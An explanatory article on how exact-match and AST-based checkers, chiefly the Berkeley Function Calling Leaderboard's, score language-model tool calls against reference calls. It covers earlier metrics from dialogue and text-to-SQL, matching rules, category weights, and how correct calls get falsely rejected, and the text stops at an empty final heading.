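# Exact-match scoring of tool calls by language-model agents: what it measures about arguments and workflows

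## Tool calls and the practice of scoring them against a reference

A tool call is a structured request by a language model to run a named tool with named arguments. The tool may be a weather service, a database search or a function that places a stock order. The model produces only text, and other software carries out the request. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) treats "function calling" and "tool use" as synonyms. An agent is a language model that works through a task by making such calls and reading the results. One bad call can spoil the whole task, so developers want to know how often a model gets its calls right. In many benchmarks, the makers write the correct call for each request in advance, and a program compares the model's call with it.

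### How an agent uses a tool

To call tools, a model needs a schema for each one that gives its name, its parameters, their types, and which of them are required. NVIDIA's documentation page *Function Calling Evaluation* gives the example `get_weather(city: str, units: str = "celsius")`, which takes a city as text and a temperature unit that defaults to Celsius. For a question about the weather in San Francisco and New York, the expected output is two calls, one per city, that both omit the units.

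The software around the model reads each call, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a reply to the user. Developers can put the schemas into the prompt as text and parse the calls out of the model's answer, or they can use dedicated API fields and leave the conversion to the server. BFCL supports both methods (*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, 2026).

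Requests differ in how many calls they need and how those calls relate to each other. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the simple case as one function called once. A parallel request needs several calls to the same function, such as the weather in several cities, and a "parallel multiple" request offers several functions and requires the model to choose and call more than one. The model can write all the calls for any of these requests at once. A multi-step request requires calls in sequence, because a later call needs a value that an earlier call returns. A multi-turn request spans several user messages, and a later message may make sense only in light of an earlier one.

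### A stock order in four calls

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to get the tool call right. Its opening example, from BFCL, is both multi-turn and multi-step. A user wants to add Omega Industries stock to a watchlist. `add_to_watchlist` takes a ticker, the short code under which a stock trades, but the user gave only the company's name. So the model first calls `get_symbol_by_name(name="Omega Industries")`, receives OMEG, and then calls `add_to_watchlist(stock="OMEG")`.

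Two turns later, the user asks for a transaction of 150 shares of the same stock at the current market value. To get that value, the model first calls `get_stock_info(symbol="OMEG")`, which returns a price of 457.23, and then places the order. The table compares the correct final call with the three wrong ones that Agarwal and colleagues give. All four use the ticker OMEG.

| Call to `place_order` | order_type | price | amount | What the order does |
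|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Buy | 457.23 | 150 | Buys shares for 68,584.50 |
| Wrong price | Buy | 557.23 | 150 | Offers 100 too much per share |
| Wrong direction | Sell | 457.23 | 150 | Sells the stock the user wanted to buy |
| Wrong amount | Buy | 457.23 | 1500 | Commits 685,845 |

Every one of these calls names the right tool and fills in every parameter with a value of a sensible type, so a test of form alone would pass them all. The price is wrong because the model skipped the `get_stock_info` step and used an invented or outdated price. The "Sell" order has three of its four arguments right but leaves the user worse off than no order at all, which is a good reason to refuse partial credit. A reader can tolerate a paraphrase in a chat answer, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, but an agent's mistakes build on each other and some are irreversible.

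The example also involves a small judgment call. In the turns that Agarwal and colleagues print, the user asks the agent to "execute a transaction" and never uses the word "buy". Buying is the natural interpretation for a stock that has just gone onto a watchlist, but the user could have meant something else. Whoever writes the correct answer has to settle such points, and every model that takes the test is then scored against those choices.

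### Reference calls, equivalent calls and two kinds of error

The stored answer is the reference call; papers also say gold call or ground-truth call. For some arguments a benchmark may list more than one accepted value. Suppose the reference names the tool $t^*$ and allows the set of values $V_p$ for each parameter $p$, and the model's call names the tool $t$ and gives the values $v_p$. Exact match then scores the call as

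$$s = \mathbf{1}[t = t^*] \cdot \prod_p \mathbf{1}[v_p \in V_p],$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. A single wrong argument brings the product to 0. Checkers have different rules for when two values agree, and a good deal depends on those rules.

Two calls are equivalent if, in the given situation, they have the same effect and return the same information. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a request for the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. The agent needs three calls, which it can make in any order because none uses the result of another. They also accept "IL" for "Illinois" and "CHI" for "Chicago". Accepting abbreviations is less certain to be right than accepting any order, because it depends on the tool. A tax function that looks up states by their full names would fail on "IL", and we can't tell from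 the words alone whether a given function works this way.

A false rejection, which many papers call a false negative, is a correct call that the checker marks wrong. A false acceptance, or false positive, is a wrong call that it marks correct. If the reference is right and the checker compares every part of the call literally, all errors are false rejections. False acceptances become possible when the reference contains a mistake or when someone loosens the checker to let more equivalent calls through. Most of the debate over exact match is about how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid errors of the other.

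### Slot filling and text-to-SQL

Researchers had this argument twice before anyone applied exact-match scoring to the tool calls of large language models, first over dialogue systems. A dialogue system turns a sentence into an intent and a set of slots, which resemble a tool name and its arguments. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example "Book a flight to Montreal tomorrow", where the intent is BookFlight, the destination is Montreal and the date is tomorrow. A system that misses only the date gets a frame accuracy of 0, because that metric requires all three. The effect on scores can be large. On ATIS, a standard collection of spoken flight enquiries, a model in *Slot-Gated Modeling for Joint Slot Filling and Intent Prediction* (Goo, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reached 94.8 on slots (an F1 score, which balances missed slots against spurious ones) and 93.6% on intents,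 but got the whole frame right for only 82.2% of sentences.

Researchers next applied reference scoring to whole conversations. In *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014), 31 competing programs tracked what callers wanted from a restaurant search line and were scored against one labelled correct state per turn. All entrants worked on the same recorded calls, so their results were directly comparable, and no team had to build a complete system or recruit users. Benchmarks that store reference tool calls have the same advantages today. The main metric in this line of work, joint goal accuracy, is 1 for a turn if the predicted state equals the labelled state and 0 otherwise. A known weakness is that the state accumulates over the conversation, so an early mistake can make every later turn score 0. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation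 Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) found that 642 of 999 test dialogues ended on a 0, and that in most of these the first 0 came near the beginning. A later round, *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), gave credit for near matches in slots with open-ended values. The strict version is still in standard use, for instance in *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026).

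Dialogue research also produced the direct forerunner of today's score. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) introduced simulated restaurant bookings in which the system has to issue an API call with four fields: cuisine, location, price range and party size. On full conversations, the paper's best model chose the right response 96.1% of the time but got every response right in only 49.4% of dialogues. *End-to-End Offline Goal-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning via Policy Gradient* (Zhou, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2017) reported "API call Exact Match", the share of calls with every parameter correct. Its model scored 76.95%, against 67.28% for the baseline. The score covers only turns where both the model and the reference dialogue made a call. The model made 81.34% of the reference calls at the right turn, so it got about 63% of them right in both timing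 and parameters.

Scoring against a reference rejected some correct calls from the start. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking for Task-Oriented Dialog* (2017) reports an evaluation in which ten people judged the system's responses. Some responses that had counted as errors were correct API calls. The system had searched immediately, while in the reference dialogue it first asked the user to confirm the part of town.

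The second field was text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the usual language for databases. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, released 80,654 questions with reference queries and scored models in two ways. Of $N$ test questions, let $N_{\text{lf}}$ be the number for which the model's query has the same text as the reference, and $N_{\text{ex}}$ the number for which it returns the correct result. Then

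$$\text{Acc}_{\text{lf}} = \frac{N_{\text{lf}}}{N}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{ex}} = \frac{N_{\text{ex}}}{N}.$$

The paper reports both text match and execution accuracy because each can misjudge a query. Text match can reject a correct query because it is written differently from the reference. For example, a search for males over 18 may test age first or gender first and return the same rows. Execution accuracy can accept a wrong query that returns the right answer by luck. Counting names and counting social security numbers may give the same total on one table, even though they are different questions. The paper's model scored 48.3% on text match and 59.4% on execution accuracy. Some of the 11-point gap comes from correct queries that text match rejected, and some may come from luck, but the two totals don't show how much comes from each.

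Later work tried to improve both the comparison of queries and the comparison of their results. *SQLNet* (2017) added a comparison of queries in a canonical form. The Spider benchmark uses a rule, described in *SyntaxSQLNet* (2018), that splits each query into clauses, compares the parts of each clause as an unordered set, and gives 1 only if all clauses match. The best model of Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, reached only 12.4% exact matching accuracy on the benchmark. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, worked on comparing results. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database, which no program can decide in general. Zhong, Yu and Klein therefore ran each query on a small set of databases, chosen from 1,000 random ones because the reference query and near copies with one altered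 detail gave different results on them.

Using this test, they found that the false-rejection rate of Spider's official metric averaged 2.5% across 21 submitted models and reached 8.1% for the worst-affected one. The metric undervalued one strong submission by 8% and scored five less accurate ones above it. It also became less reliable as queries grew more complex.

The 2.5% may well not hold for tool calls. Spider's metric did not check the constants in a query, which are the numbers and names that a user supplies, and Zhong, Yu and Klein adjusted their own test to match. Those values make up most of what a scorer can compare in a tool call. Text-to-SQL researchers never settled on one of the two scores. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) still reports both and describes execution accuracy as the more faithful in most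 cases.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Checking a tool call by executing it is easy when the call only reads from a database, but harder when it buys shares. The first benchmarks of tool use by large language models, among them APIBench, API-Bank and ToolBench, appeared in 2023. APIBench came from Gorilla, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and *Notation Matters* (2026) traces the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) to the same project. The leaderboard was online by 13 March 2024, when Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that the Gorilla team's own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten.

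At first, BFCL used both of the methods known from text-to-SQL. *APIGen* (2024) describes it as a test of 2,000 cases that scored some calls by comparing their structure and others by running them. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), which presents an IBM model, reports that results from running calls to web services were brittle because the services were sometimes unavailable or limited the number of calls. A model's score could therefore depend on the state of an outside server.

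The benchmark grew quickly. According to Gorilla's release notes, the second version, with data from real users, came out on 20 August 2024, and the third, with multi-turn and multi-step tasks, on 21 September. The team scores those tasks by the final state of a simulated environment. A fourth version, listed on Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* package page, added web search, memory and sensitivity to formats. When Patil and colleagues presented the work in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, they called it the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. They reported that the best models did very well on single-turn calls but had more trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions made along the way.

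For single-turn requests, the core of BFCL is still a comparison with a reference. Patil and colleagues explain in a lay summary that checking the structure of a call, without running the tool, lets them cover thousands of functions. Agarwal and colleagues, working with six benchmarks, often could not run the tools because many were private and belonged to third parties. The comparison also costs almost nothing and gives the same verdict every time, which cannot be expected of a language model acting as judge. BFCL compares calls using their abstract syntax trees (ASTs), a parsed form that separates the function's name from its arguments and their values, so differences in spacing or in the order of named arguments do not affect the result.

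## How a checker compares a call with the reference call

BFCL's checker runs a fixed series of tests on each call and stops at the first failure. The code change *feat*, which added version 3 of BFCL to Meta's open-source toolkit Llama Stack, contains the whole procedure for Python calls.

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of a UK government collection of AI evaluations, prints one test item in full. A user has a die that rolls a six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, with three required parameters: the integers `n` (trials) and `k` (successes), and the decimal `p` (the probability of success). The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The function does the calculation, so the model only has to take three numbers from the question and assign them to the right parameters.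 The item belongs to a group that BFCL scored by running the function, but its reference call works equally well for AST matching.

### Parsing the call

When a model writes its call as text, the checker removes line breaks, adds square brackets if they are missing, and passes the result to a Python parser. The parser returns the function's name and a list of argument names with their values. Text that is not valid Python scores 0, even if it is a correct call with an introductory sentence before it.

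A weak model can lose many points at this first step. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (Kavathekar, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models of 1.35 to 3.82 billion parameters on function calling. Examples in the prompt helped, and fine-tuning helped more, but the models still had serious trouble keeping to the required output format.

The parser evaluates simple arithmetic, so `p=3/5` becomes 0.6 and passes. But it keeps only named arguments. `calc_binomial_probability(20, 5, 0.6)` is valid Python and would return the right answer, yet the parser drops the three unnamed values and the checker then reports that `n` is missing. Java and JavaScript calls have their own parsers, and the checker converts their values from each language's notation.

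### Name, parameters, types and values

The checker then applies these tests:

1. The function's name must equal the name in the reference call.
2. The call must include every parameter that the schema marks as required.
3. Every parameter in the call must appear in both the schema and the reference.
4. Each value must have the type that the schema gives for it.
5. Each value must agree with one of the accepted values.
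6. If the call leaves out a parameter that the reference lists, the reference must allow the omission.

The type test catches mismatches that the value test would miss. Python treats 20.0 and 20 as equal, so `n=20.0` would pass a plain comparison of values, but it fails the type test when the schema requires an integer. The checker makes one exception, accepting an integer where the schema requires a decimal number. A number in quotation marks, such as `n="20"`, fails.

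The last test deals with default values. A model may omit a parameter if the reference includes an empty string among its accepted values. For example, if a weather function defaults to Celsius, the list for `units` could contain "celsius" and an empty string, so that a model could either state the unit or leave it out. Agarwal and colleagues write that BFCL treats every parameter in the reference as required, but according to the code, this is true only of parameters whose accepted values don't include an empty string.

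Two lists match only if they hold the same elements in the same order. A dictionary, which is a set of named fields, may have its fields in any order, and each field has its own accepted values. A list of dictionaries must have the same number of dictionaries as the reference list, in the same order. The checker tests types only one level into a nested value because, according to a comment in the code, deeper checks would be complicated and the current items do not need them.

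The checker also recognizes only certain type names. *bfcl guide*, a personal guide to the benchmark, points out that BFCL's schemas use "dict" where OpenAI's standard uses "object". Anyone who applies the checker to schemas from elsewhere has to convert them first.

### Comparing strings

Before BFCL's code compares two strings, it deletes all spaces and seven punctuation marks (comma, period, slash, hyphen, underscore, asterisk and caret), converts the rest to lower case, and turns single quotation marks into double ones. According to a comment in the code, this is so that a model does not lose a point for writing "April 1,2024" where the reference has "April 1, 2024". The code therefore ignores considerably more than Agarwal and colleagues report, since they write that BFCL ignores only differences in case.

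In one of the failures that Agarwal and colleagues list, the model gave the date as "15 June" and the place as "Office conference room", while the reference had "15th June" and "office conference room". Under the rule in the code, the places match and the call fails only on the date, because "15june" and "15thjune" are different strings. Another example on their list, a timestamp without the final Z that marks universal time, also fails under this rule. So the rejections are real, but the description of the rule is too narrow. The mistake may come from the checker's error message for strings, which ends with "Case insensitive" and mentions none of the other adjustments.

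This leniency can let a wrong date pass, because "1/12/2024" and "11/2/2024" both become "1122024" once the code removes the slashes. A model would have to make a very particular mistake for this to matter. The code also deletes decimal points, but only in strings, so it still compares numeric values exactly.

### Several calls, or none

If a request needs several parallel calls, the checker first compares the number of calls the model made with the number of reference calls. It then takes the reference calls one at a time and pairs each with the model's first unused call that passes all the tests. The order of the model's calls makes no difference. If any reference call has no match, the whole item scores 0.

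Computer scientists call this a greedy method because it never revises an earlier pairing. It can reject a correct answer when one call satisfies two reference calls. Suppose a user wants one hotel room on the second or third floor and another on the second. The first reference call accepts floors 2 and 3, and the second accepts only floor 2. A model that books floor 2 and then floor 3 has done what the user asked. But the greedy method pairs the floor 2 booking with the first reference call, which leaves only the floor 3 booking for the second reference call, so it rejects the item.

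Maximum bipartite matching avoids this by finding the pairing with the most matches. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, built it into their evaluation library, AuditKIT. They read the scoring code of eight other tools and found greedy pairing in BFCL, agentevals and DeepEval. The two methods can give different results only where accepted values overlap. If three calls are for three different cities, each call fits only one reference, so greedy pairing gives the same result.

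Some requests have no correct call, because none of the available functions can do what the user wants. Patil and colleagues include abstaining among the abilities that BFCL tests. For these "irrelevance" items, the checker has no reference call to compare with and only tests whether the output contains a call. An ordinary reply in English does not parse as a call, so it counts as a correct refusal. A badly formed call does not parse either, so it also counts as a correct refusal. BFCL also has a few "relevance" items that require a call, and any call passes, even one to the wrong function.

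### The formula and its arithmetic

The tests on parameters add one factor to the exact-match formula, in which $t$, $t^*$, $v_p$ and $V_p$ mean the same as before. Let $P$ be the set of parameters in the model's call, $R$ the parameters that the schema requires, and $A$ the parameters that the reference lists. If the call omits a parameter $p$ in $A$, then $v_p$ is a blank, which belongs to $V_p$ only if the reference allows the omission. The score for a single call is

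$$s = \mathbf{1}[t = t^*] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R \subseteq P \subseteq A] \cdot \prod_{p \in A} \mathbf{1}[v_p \in V_p],$$

where two values agree only if their types agree too. The middle factor is 1 if the call has every required parameter and no unexpected one. An item with several parallel calls scores 1 if the checker finds a partner with $s = 1$ for every reference call. Accuracy on $N$ items is the mean of their scores, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$.

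Because the score is a product, it falls quickly as calls have more arguments. If a model gets the tool's name right 95% of the time and each of four arguments right 95% of the time, with independent errors, its exact-match score is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. If each item needs three such calls, the score drops to $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%, even though the model is just as accurate on each part. A difference in exact-match scores between two benchmarks therefore partly reflects how many arguments their items have.

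Independence is a strong assumption. The score for one call would be 75% if no two errors fell in the same call, and 95% if all five parts always failed together. Errors probably cluster somewhat, since a vague request can make several arguments hard at once, and the real score would then be above the 77% that independence gives.

The same 77% could come from a model that always chooses the right tool and fills in three arguments correctly but gets the date wrong in 23% of calls. A developer would want to know which model they have, because rewriting the description of the date parameter might fix this one but would do very little for the first.

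BFCL's checker records a reason for each failed call, such as a wrong function name, a missing parameter or a wrong type, and a developer who runs the benchmark can count these reasons. But the checker stops at the first failure, so it records a call with a wrong type in one argument and a wrong value in the next only as a type error. A call to the wrong function gives no information about arguments. To score the name, the set of parameters and each value separately, a checker would have to continue after a failure. Kavathekar and colleagues partly separate the scores by using different metrics for syntax, meaning and the ability to produce structured output.

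### Other rules for the same calls

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolCall*, convert seven public benchmarks to one format and score models on them with several metrics. Their "strict precision" gives 1 to an item if the model makes the right number of calls and every one names a correct tool. It ignores the arguments. Their "strict parameter accuracy" does check the arguments, and it awards credit in proportion:

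$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|C_i|} \sum_{c \in C_i} m(c),$$

where $C_i$ is the set of calls that the model makes for item $i$, and $m(c)$ is 1 if call $c$ matches a reference call in its name and all its values. If the model makes too few calls, empty ones that score 0 fill the gaps. A flexible version of the metric also accepts a call whose text is similar enough to the reference. It requires at least 0.7 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. One wrong word in a long argument would not bring a call below that threshold.

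Liang and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model reaches 93.0% strict precision on single-turn requests and beats leading commercial models. That figure covers only the choice of tools, despite the word "strict".

The table applies five rules to the request for sales tax in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland, which needs three calls. In the last column, the model makes all three calls and a fourth for a city the user never mentioned.

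| Rule | All correct, in a different order | One wrong amount | All correct, plus a fourth city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal equality of the two lists of calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BFCL's parallel rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subset matching (every reference call must appear, extra calls are free) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict precision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict parameter accuracy | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The best rule depends on what the tools do. An unnecessary tax calculation does almost no harm, so subset matching would be reasonable here. It would be a bad rule for a stock broker's agent, because it would pass an agent that made the right trade and then an unwanted one. Literal equality makes sense where the order of calls matters. Agarwal and colleagues switched to a version of their checker that requires the reference order for one of their six datasets, in which calls change files and send messages.

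Proportional credit makes better use of partly correct answers, but in the stock example, an agent that looks up the price and then sells instead of buying would get half the credit for the turn. The formula as written also doesn't penalize an agent for placing a correct order twice, because both copies match a reference call. One solution is to report both kinds of score. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) explains that ACEBench, another benchmark of tool use, has one score for single steps and another that credits a turn only when every call in it is correct.

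Arora and colleagues found that RAGAS sorts the calls and compares them as sets, while Promptfoo's `tool-call-f1` metric compares only tool names. Two teams can report "tool-call accuracy" and mean quite different things, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

### The case for exact match

The strongest practical argument for comparing calls is that nobody has to run them. Agarwal and colleagues collected answers from eight models to about 180,000 requests. Running the calls in those answers would have required access to every service and some way to undo the orders, bookings and messages.

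The checker's verdicts are also repeatable, and each can be traced to a particular test. Agarwal and colleagues tried two alternatives before settling on AST matching. BLEU, a text-similarity measure from machine translation, gave high scores to some calls that would not have worked and low scores to some correct calls with cosmetic differences. A language model used as a judge was expensive and inconsistent, and it often passed calls with subtly wrong values.

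A model's score can change between runs even if the checker always gives the same verdict on the same call, because the model's output varies. When Agarwal and colleagues ran an earlier set of models 20 times, 10% to 22% of each model's outcomes changed at least once. Much of this variation averages out over thousands of items, but a small difference between two models after one run each may be due to chance.

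The method works best when a request determines every argument and the tool accepts only one form of each. The die question meets both conditions, since the only sensible values are 20, 5 and 0.6. Free text is much harder to score, because no list of accepted values can cover every good subject line for an email.

### BFCL's categories, weights and scores

BFCL's fourth version gives most of its weight to tasks that AST matching does not score. The *bfcl_v4* documentation page for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, lists the categories and the formula for the overall score.

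| Group | Weight | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 10% | Single-turn requests in Python, Java and JavaScript |
| Live | 10% | Single-turn requests with functions and questions from real users |
| Hallucination | 10% | Requests that none of the functions can satisfy |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Conversations, some with a missing function, a missing parameter or a very long context |
| Agentic | 40% | Web search and memory |

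AST matching determines the scores for only the live and non-live groups, which together make up 20% of the overall score. A model that improved by five points in both groups would gain one point overall. Within the agentic group, web search and memory count equally, according to *ImproveAnyTask* (2026).

The weights have little to do with the number of items. EvalScope lists 5,106 items. The live group has 1,351, of which 1,053 offer several functions and require one call. Only 40 live items need parallel calls, so a score on those alone would be very noisy. The hallucination group has 1,124 items. The 16 relevance items do not count toward the overall score.

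Overall scores from different papers are not always comparable. The web search category requires a paid search service or a replacement for it, and some researchers leave it out. Gorilla's software counts any skipped category as 0, so a model with 70% in every other group would get 56% overall. *ImproveAnyTask* instead removes web search from the formula and rescales the other weights, which would give the same model 70%. The paper warns that its figure can't be compared with the official one.

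Single-turn scores are high, at least on the simplest items. *Agent-Reflex* notes that a model can score close to the maximum on non-live calls and still fail the multi-turn categories. For example, the small starting model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), from October, gets 95.5% of simple Python calls right, but only 76.5% of live items and 21.9% of multi-turn ones. Part of the gap between non-live and live scores may come from training data. *STAR* (2026) warns that models trained on public datasets may already have seen the non-live items, which date from BFCL's first version. The live items were meant to reduce this problem.

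Larger models do much better on conversations. In tests that Agarwal and colleagues published in May 2026, GPT-5.3-chat scored 84.1% on BFCL's single-turn calls under the official checker. Some of the remaining 16% were correct calls that the checker rejected. GPT-5.4 completed 77.3% of the turns in a sample of multi-turn items. This test was more lenient than the leaderboard's because every turn started from a correct history, while BFCL fails a whole conversation if one turn goes wrong. Models released since then may well score higher on both.

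Results in the same October paper show how an overall score can hide large changes in a model's behavior. After fine-tuning on cleaned data, its small model rose from 21.9% to 26.6% on multi-turn items, stayed level on live calls, and lost 3.3 points on non-live calls. It also became worse at refusing, falling from 88.8% to 75.0% on non-live irrelevance items and from 81.1% to 74.4% on live ones. If the two irrelevance scores count equally, then under the official weights the multi-turn improvement adds 1.4 points to the overall score, while the irrelevance and non-live declines subtract 1.0 and 0.3, so the overall score would barely move.

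How well do the items separate strong models from weak ones? Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL* fits a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing, to 441,086 responses on 4,133 items. The model gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $z$, and predicts a correct answer with probability

$$p = \sigma(\theta - z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - z)}}.$$

The lab fitted the model on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest, where it reached an AUC of 0.902. So if we pick one correct and one incorrect response at random, the model gives the correct one a higher probability of being correct about 90% of the time. One number per language model and one per item therefore predict most outcomes well. The lab also classifies BFCL as not yet saturated.

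A high AUC is weaker evidence than it may seem that the items separate strong models from weak ones. Items that every model passes or every model fails are easy to predict, so they raise the AUC, but they don't help anyone choose between models. The Rasch model also assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, so it can't identify items that do this badly.

Agarwal and colleagues counted more directly, though across five benchmarks together and with their own, more lenient checker. All eight of their models solved the same 26.9% of the test requests, and none solved another 14.3%. The remaining 58.8% distinguish between at least two models. The requests that no model solved may be hard, but a wrong reference call would produce the same result, and the request would then appear very difficult in the Rasch model.

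## Correct calls that are counted as errors

A correct call can fail because the reference call is wrong, because the checker can't parse the model's call, or because the reference omits the form the model used. These faults need different fixes, and some lower a model's score far more than others.

### The same answers under two checkers

Agarwal and colleagues scored the same 155,611 answers from GPT-5.3-chat twice, first with BFCL's checker and then with a more lenient checker of their own, so every change in the score comes from the checker. The answers cover BFCL's single-turn items, three larger collections (Hermes, Glaive and xLAM-60K), and ConFETTI, a small set of conversations that human annotators wrote.

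| Dataset | Answers | Score, BFCL's checker | Score, new checker | Only BFCL's rejects | Only the new one rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% | 67 | 6 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% | 2,531 | 139 |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% | 37,277 | 2 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% | 39,302 | 323 |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% | 269 | 0 |

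On BFCL's own items, replacing BFCL's checker with the new one raises the score by 2.6 points. The new checker accepts 67 (18%) of the 373 answers that BFCL's checker rejected. On xLAM-60K, the same change raises the score by 65 points.

The 0% on ConFETTI strongly suggests that the 65-point loss has a cause other than harmless differences of format, since a model that gets 84% of BFCL's items right is very unlikely to get all 506 others wrong. BFCL's makers wrote the checker for their own files, and its table of type names omits "object" and "number", although both are standard in JSON Schema, the usual notation for describing tools. When the checker encounters an "object" parameter, it raises an error and marks the whole item wrong, whatever the model wrote.

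Much of the loss on the other four datasets therefore comes from a portability fault, and converting the type names would remove a good part of it. The exact share is unknown because the totals don't separate items that crashed the checker from those it compared and rejected. The 2.6-point loss on BFCL's own items is the table's best guide to how much strict comparison itself lowers scores, because the checker and the data are compatible there.

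Agarwal and colleagues label an answer a "false negative" when BFCL's checker rejects it and the new checker accepts it. The label therefore shows only that the two checkers disagree, not that the answer is correct. If the new checker wrongly accepts an answer that BFCL's checker rejects, the table counts it as a false negative for BFCL. The team tested the new checker with unit tests, a manual review of random entries, and a language model as judge. The language-model judge is weak support, because the same team had decided against using one for the main scoring after it passed calls with subtly wrong values.

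### Identical calls that fail

Some of the rejected calls match the reference byte for byte. One passes `sync_salesforce_data` an argument named `authentication_details`, which contains one group of fields for Salesforce and another for Pega, a second business system. The schema gives the argument's type as "object", which is missing from the table in BFCL's checker, so the checker stops with an error. Adding "object" to the table would prevent the crash, but the checker still couldn't compare objects nested inside other objects. The new checker compares each field, at every level, with its own part of the schema.

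A second kind of identical call fails because of the way BFCL stores its references. Every argument in a reference has a list of accepted values, even if there is only one. The function `find_common_elements` takes an argument that is itself a list of lists:

`arrays=[[1,2,3,4,5], [2,3,4,6,7], [2,3,8,9,10]]`

The reference holds exactly this value, but the checker treats the outer brackets as a list of alternatives. It accepts only a value equal to one of the three inner lists, so it rejects the correct one. Agarwal and colleagues solve this with a new checker that consults the schema and treats the whole reference as one value if the parameter's elements are themselves lists. An extra pair of brackets around the reference would probably have solved it too, so the error comes partly from how the data was converted to BFCL's format.

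In both examples, anyone who compares the two calls can see that they are the same without having to judge what they mean. A developer can find such faults by using the checker to compare each reference call with itself. Any mismatch indicates a defect in the software or the data.

### List order, omitted defaults and spelling

Other rejected calls do differ from the reference, but the difference may not matter. In one, the model searches for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", while the reference lists "mystery" first. The call fails because BFCL's checker requires lists to be in the same order. In another, `calculate_gpa` receives a student's courses and grades in a different order from the reference, which cannot change the average.

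The new checker compares lists as multisets, ignoring order but counting repeated elements. This is right for keywords and grades, but it would be wrong for a tool that takes latitude and longitude as a list of two numbers, or a list of destinations in order of travel. The schema gives all of these the type "array", so a checker that uses only types will be wrong for some tools whether it ignores order or enforces it.

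Omitted defaults are easier to judge when the documentation is complete. For example, a model calls `top_players_by_matchmaking(limit=50)`, and the reference call also includes `page=0`. The description of `page` includes "Default is 0", so the tool would use 0 anyway. BFCL's checker does not use parameter descriptions, and this reference did not mark `page` as optional, so the omission counts as an error. The new checker extracts the default from the description and accepts the omission only if the default equals the reference value.

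A checker that required every argument to be present could fail a correct call for omitting a default value. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, examined 630 requests from BFCL for which some model had produced a wrong value. Of the 1,719 correct argument values in those requests, 185 (11%) were defaults that the user had not mentioned.

Strings cause the most difficult cases. Rejecting "15 June" because the expected answer is "15th June" is clearly a mistake for any tool a person would want to use. A timestamp without a final Z is a less clear case. Agarwal and colleagues write that "1990-05-15T00:00:00" and the same string with a Z denote the identical instant. But under the ISO 8601 date standard, a time without a Z or an offset is local time, so the two agree only if the tool assumes universal time. The difference is unlikely to matter for the date of birth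 in this example, but for a meeting in Tokyo it would be nine hours.

The new checker first removes differences in case, spacing, punctuation and timestamp format. If two strings still differ and the reference contains a space, it uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each string into a vector. It accepts the pair if the cosine similarity of the vectors $a$ and $b$ is high enough:

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} \geq 0.85.$$

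Comparing text arguments by embedding similarity accepts ordinary paraphrases. It may also accept a message with one wrong word, because long strings that differ by only one word tend to have similar embeddings, even if that word reverses the meaning.

Agarwal and colleagues count more than one answer as correct for the sales-tax request for Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. One of these answers changes both the order and the spelling. It starts with Portland, gives the states as "OR", "IL" and "CA", and gives Chicago as "CHI".

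BFCL's rule for parallel calls accepts the new order, but BFCL accepts the abbreviations only if the person who wrote the reference included them. The rules Agarwal and colleagues give for their own checker would also reject "IL". Removing case and punctuation leaves "il" and "illinois", which still differ, and the similarity test does not apply because "Illinois" has no space. The checker would therefore need a list of accepted values to accept the team's own example of an acceptable variation.

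### Paraphrased requests

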